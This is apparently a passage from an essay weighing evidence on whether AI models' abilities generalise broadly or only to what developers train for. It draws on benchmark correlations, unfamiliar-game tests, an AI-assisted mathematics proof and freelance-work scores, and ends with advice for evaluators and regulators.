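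| World | Different subjects, one family | One subject, two families | Different subjects and families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Contingent, developers pay for subjects | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Contingent, developers pay for benchmark families | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Only the last row resembles Wu and colleagues' example of history and chemistry. If developers had given models real skill in history, scores on two history tests from different families should correlate more strongly than scores on MMLU's history and chemistry tests. Wu and colleagues reported the opposite. So a family gap suggests at most that developers prepare models for particular benchmarks and that the preparation doesn't carry over, and it is not evidence for separate skills in general.

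A deep world could also have a family gap if models differed in how well they handled each family's format or scoring. We therefore can't tell which world we are in from the size of the gap, and have to rely mostly on other evidence.

### The case that generalisation is narrow

One argument is that benchmarks are a poor measure of general competence, so a rise in all of them proves little. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected performance across the whole range of tasks it might face:

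generality = average of *f*(*t*), over tasks *t* drawn from that range

Here *f*(*t*) is the model's performance on task *t*, from 0 to 1. A benchmark instead averages over a fixed set of tasks, which developers know about and can work towards. Dhar and colleagues compare this to an engineer who designs a robot for handball and badminton that then fails at polo. They also plot models' scores on the first two versions of ARC-AGI against their rankings on LMArena. ARC-AGI is a set of abstract puzzles that many people treat as a test of intelligence, while LMArena ranks models by having users vote for the better of two answers. Models that did better on ARC-AGI did not always do better on LMArena. This is modest evidence, since voters may reward style as well as competence.

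Their own measure of generality is also flawed, because it reflects how predictably a model fails more than how broad its abilities are. It depends on how tightly the model's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. By their formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder is more general than one that solves everything up to difficulty 10.

Benchmarks may also leave out whole kinds of ability. In *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), Mineault, Griffiths and Escola attribute models' uneven abilities to missing training signals. They argue that some mental functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, which makes them hard for models to learn from human text. Examples include judging one's own knowledge, changing approach and learning over a lifetime. They present evidence that current benchmarks hardly measure these functions. If they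 are right, we can infer little about these abilities from strong correlations among existing tests.

#### The growing chasm

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Developers can reward a model for thousands of correct proofs or pieces of code because a program can check each attempt, but nobody can check as easily whether a research question was worth asking.

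Their main evidence comes from an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team worked with researchers who had written two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each paper's research question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 for model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

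The agents did all the engineering without help, and they proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. But they abandoned these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They were told to get AI reviews of their drafts, and in dozens of rounds these reviews never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, showed nearly all of the same failures in a repeat of one experiment.

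Poor judgement about when there is enough evidence and reluctance to change approach are much like the weaknesses that Mineault and colleagues describe. However, the study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that the core team is known for its position in this debate, which could influence the research. It adds that the co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on early conclusions.

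Two case studies from one summer also can't show that a chasm is growing. Showing that would take repeated tests of both kinds of task, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run. The models tested are no longer the strongest available, which matters a good deal because scores rose so much in the following months.

More recently, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index. A model can therefore score highest on the general factor and still not be good enough for a particular job.

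### The case that generalisation is broad

Most of the correlation studies provide little evidence about today's leading models, because they mainly tested much weaker ones. The best evidence on leading models comes from 2026 tests that used unfamiliar tasks.

#### Unfamiliar games

*ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026), a technical report from ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, still supported the narrow view. It described frontier models' reasoning as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that they reasoned well only about things their training had covered.

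The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the games, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

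TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the second score came from the standard software. Astra scored 62.7% with that software, so the like-for-like rise is still very large.

The games in the scored set are not public, so Astra can't simply have memorised solutions. But developers knew the format and had public examples, so they could have trained models on similar games. Outsiders can't tell how much of the jump in score came from such training. ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

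Developers are less likely to have prepared for Earthborne Rangers, a relatively obscure board game in which players explore a wilderness and complete objectives. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models get better at the game with practice. Each model usually plays ten times, taking notes, and only the last two games count. When Epoch launched the test, it found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve with repeated play. By October, in one version of the experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the 21 objectives when it played ten games instead of two. Other frontier models completed two or three more.

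Some of the progress on this test was narrower than it looked. GPT-6 Astra's score rose sharply at first because it had found a card that bypasses much of the game's strategy. This was legitimate play, and the best human player had used the same card. Epoch banned it to measure learning of the whole game. Even with the ban, frontier models now score above the median human on average.

Epoch also reports that models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones on MirrorCode, a benchmark where models have to rebuild large software packages from scratch. Training data is much scarcer for the rare languages, so the models must be reusing what they learned from the common ones. This is good evidence of transfer, though between closely related skills.

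#### Open problems in mathematics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No training set could have contained the proof, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

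A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had escaped mathematicians for more than 160 years, so recall of a known solution can't explain the result. Claude did not work alone. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. In August, three months before the proof, Epoch's impression from mathematicians was that AI's insights so far were all of a kind that people regularly have. That impression now needs revisiting, at least for mathematics.

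But the proof doesn't show that mathematical ability transfers to anything else. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can check the answers, and developers have invested heavily in it. A contingent world could produce this proof, just as it produced AlphaGo. A model that became better at planning a marketing campaign, for example, because of its mathematical training would be evidence of transfer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics. These results go beyond mathematics, but theoretical physics relies heavily on it.

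#### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index covers much more varied work, giving AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

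This is the strongest evidence that the chasm is not growing everywhere, because no program can check whether a client would accept an animated advertisement. It also shows that the research experiment is out of date, because Opus 4.8, the main model that Kirgis and colleagues tested, scored about a fifth as much on this index as Fable 5.2. However, a freelance project comes with a brief and often with files to work from, so the agent doesn't have to decide what is worth doing, which is where the research agents failed.

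Better test conditions account for some of the rise. For the models up to Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety had introduced stronger agent software, allowed up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise the work. Fable 5 cost more to run, so it also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.

Success on the index was also uneven in ways that a single ability would not obviously explain. Projects that took professionals longer were no harder for the models. When the Center published its results, models still couldn't transcribe music, though they could finish some digital art in minutes. Skill at unfamiliar games evidently doesn't guarantee success at professional work either. GPT-6 Astra completed almost every game in ARC-AGI-3 under favourable conditions but scored only about 21% in Anthropic's comparison.

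Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reaches a similar view from personal use. Mollick defines artificial general intelligence as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer, and judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. The model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors.

#### What would settle the question?

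Both sides can accept nearly all of these results. They disagree about whether current models' breadth comes from transfer or from training on a very wide range of tasks. Epoch's author sees no limit in principle to broad training, but expects that in a contingent world developers would have to pay for every improvement, so progress would slow if investment did. In a deep world, models would keep improving even in areas that nobody had paid to improve.

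In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra asks whether models could train mostly on games, code and other simulated tasks and then do well where data is hard to collect. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the "growing chasm" article, agrees that this kind of transfer is worth watching for. Scores on games and on freelance work both rose sharply in 2026, but developers were training for many things at once, so the timing doesn't show that progress on one caused progress on the other.

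My reading of the evidence would be misleading if it treated these as the only two options.

 A mixture fits the evidence better: transfer is strong between close neighbours, such as programming languages, and much less certain between distant skills.

### What to infer from a high score on one family

A model that does well on MMLU will probably rank well on most other tests, because the general factor is large whether or not models generalise well. But a change in training that raises the MMLU score may not improve the model elsewhere. Developers can check this by training a second version without the material that resembles MMLU. If the two versions do equally well on tests of the same subjects from another benchmark family, the material's main effect was to raise the MMLU score.

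Evaluators outside the company usually can't do that, but they can test the same skill in a second family with a different format and report the software and budget they used. They can also compare a new score with what the model's general ability would predict, as Epoch does for Earthborne Rangers. A model that scores far above the prediction may have a special strength or may have been prepared for the test.

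Good rankings don't guarantee accurate scores. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and calibrated it on older models. Its rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with those of human judges, yet it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the 6.25% that people gave it.

A few realistic trials may show better than another benchmark whether a model can do a whole job. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes a trial in which an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. Many benchmarks test coding, but publishing an app involves many other steps.

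When scores rise sharply in one benchmark family, policymakers have good reason to test for other abilities, including dangerous ones, because scores tend to rise together whatever the cause. Low scores offer little reassurance, because Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 62.7% to 99.9% with different software around the same model, and a model that learns during a task may exceed its pre-release test results. If a regulation takes effect at a certain score on one public benchmark family, developers can train towards or away from that score, so regulators need some tests that developers haven't seen.
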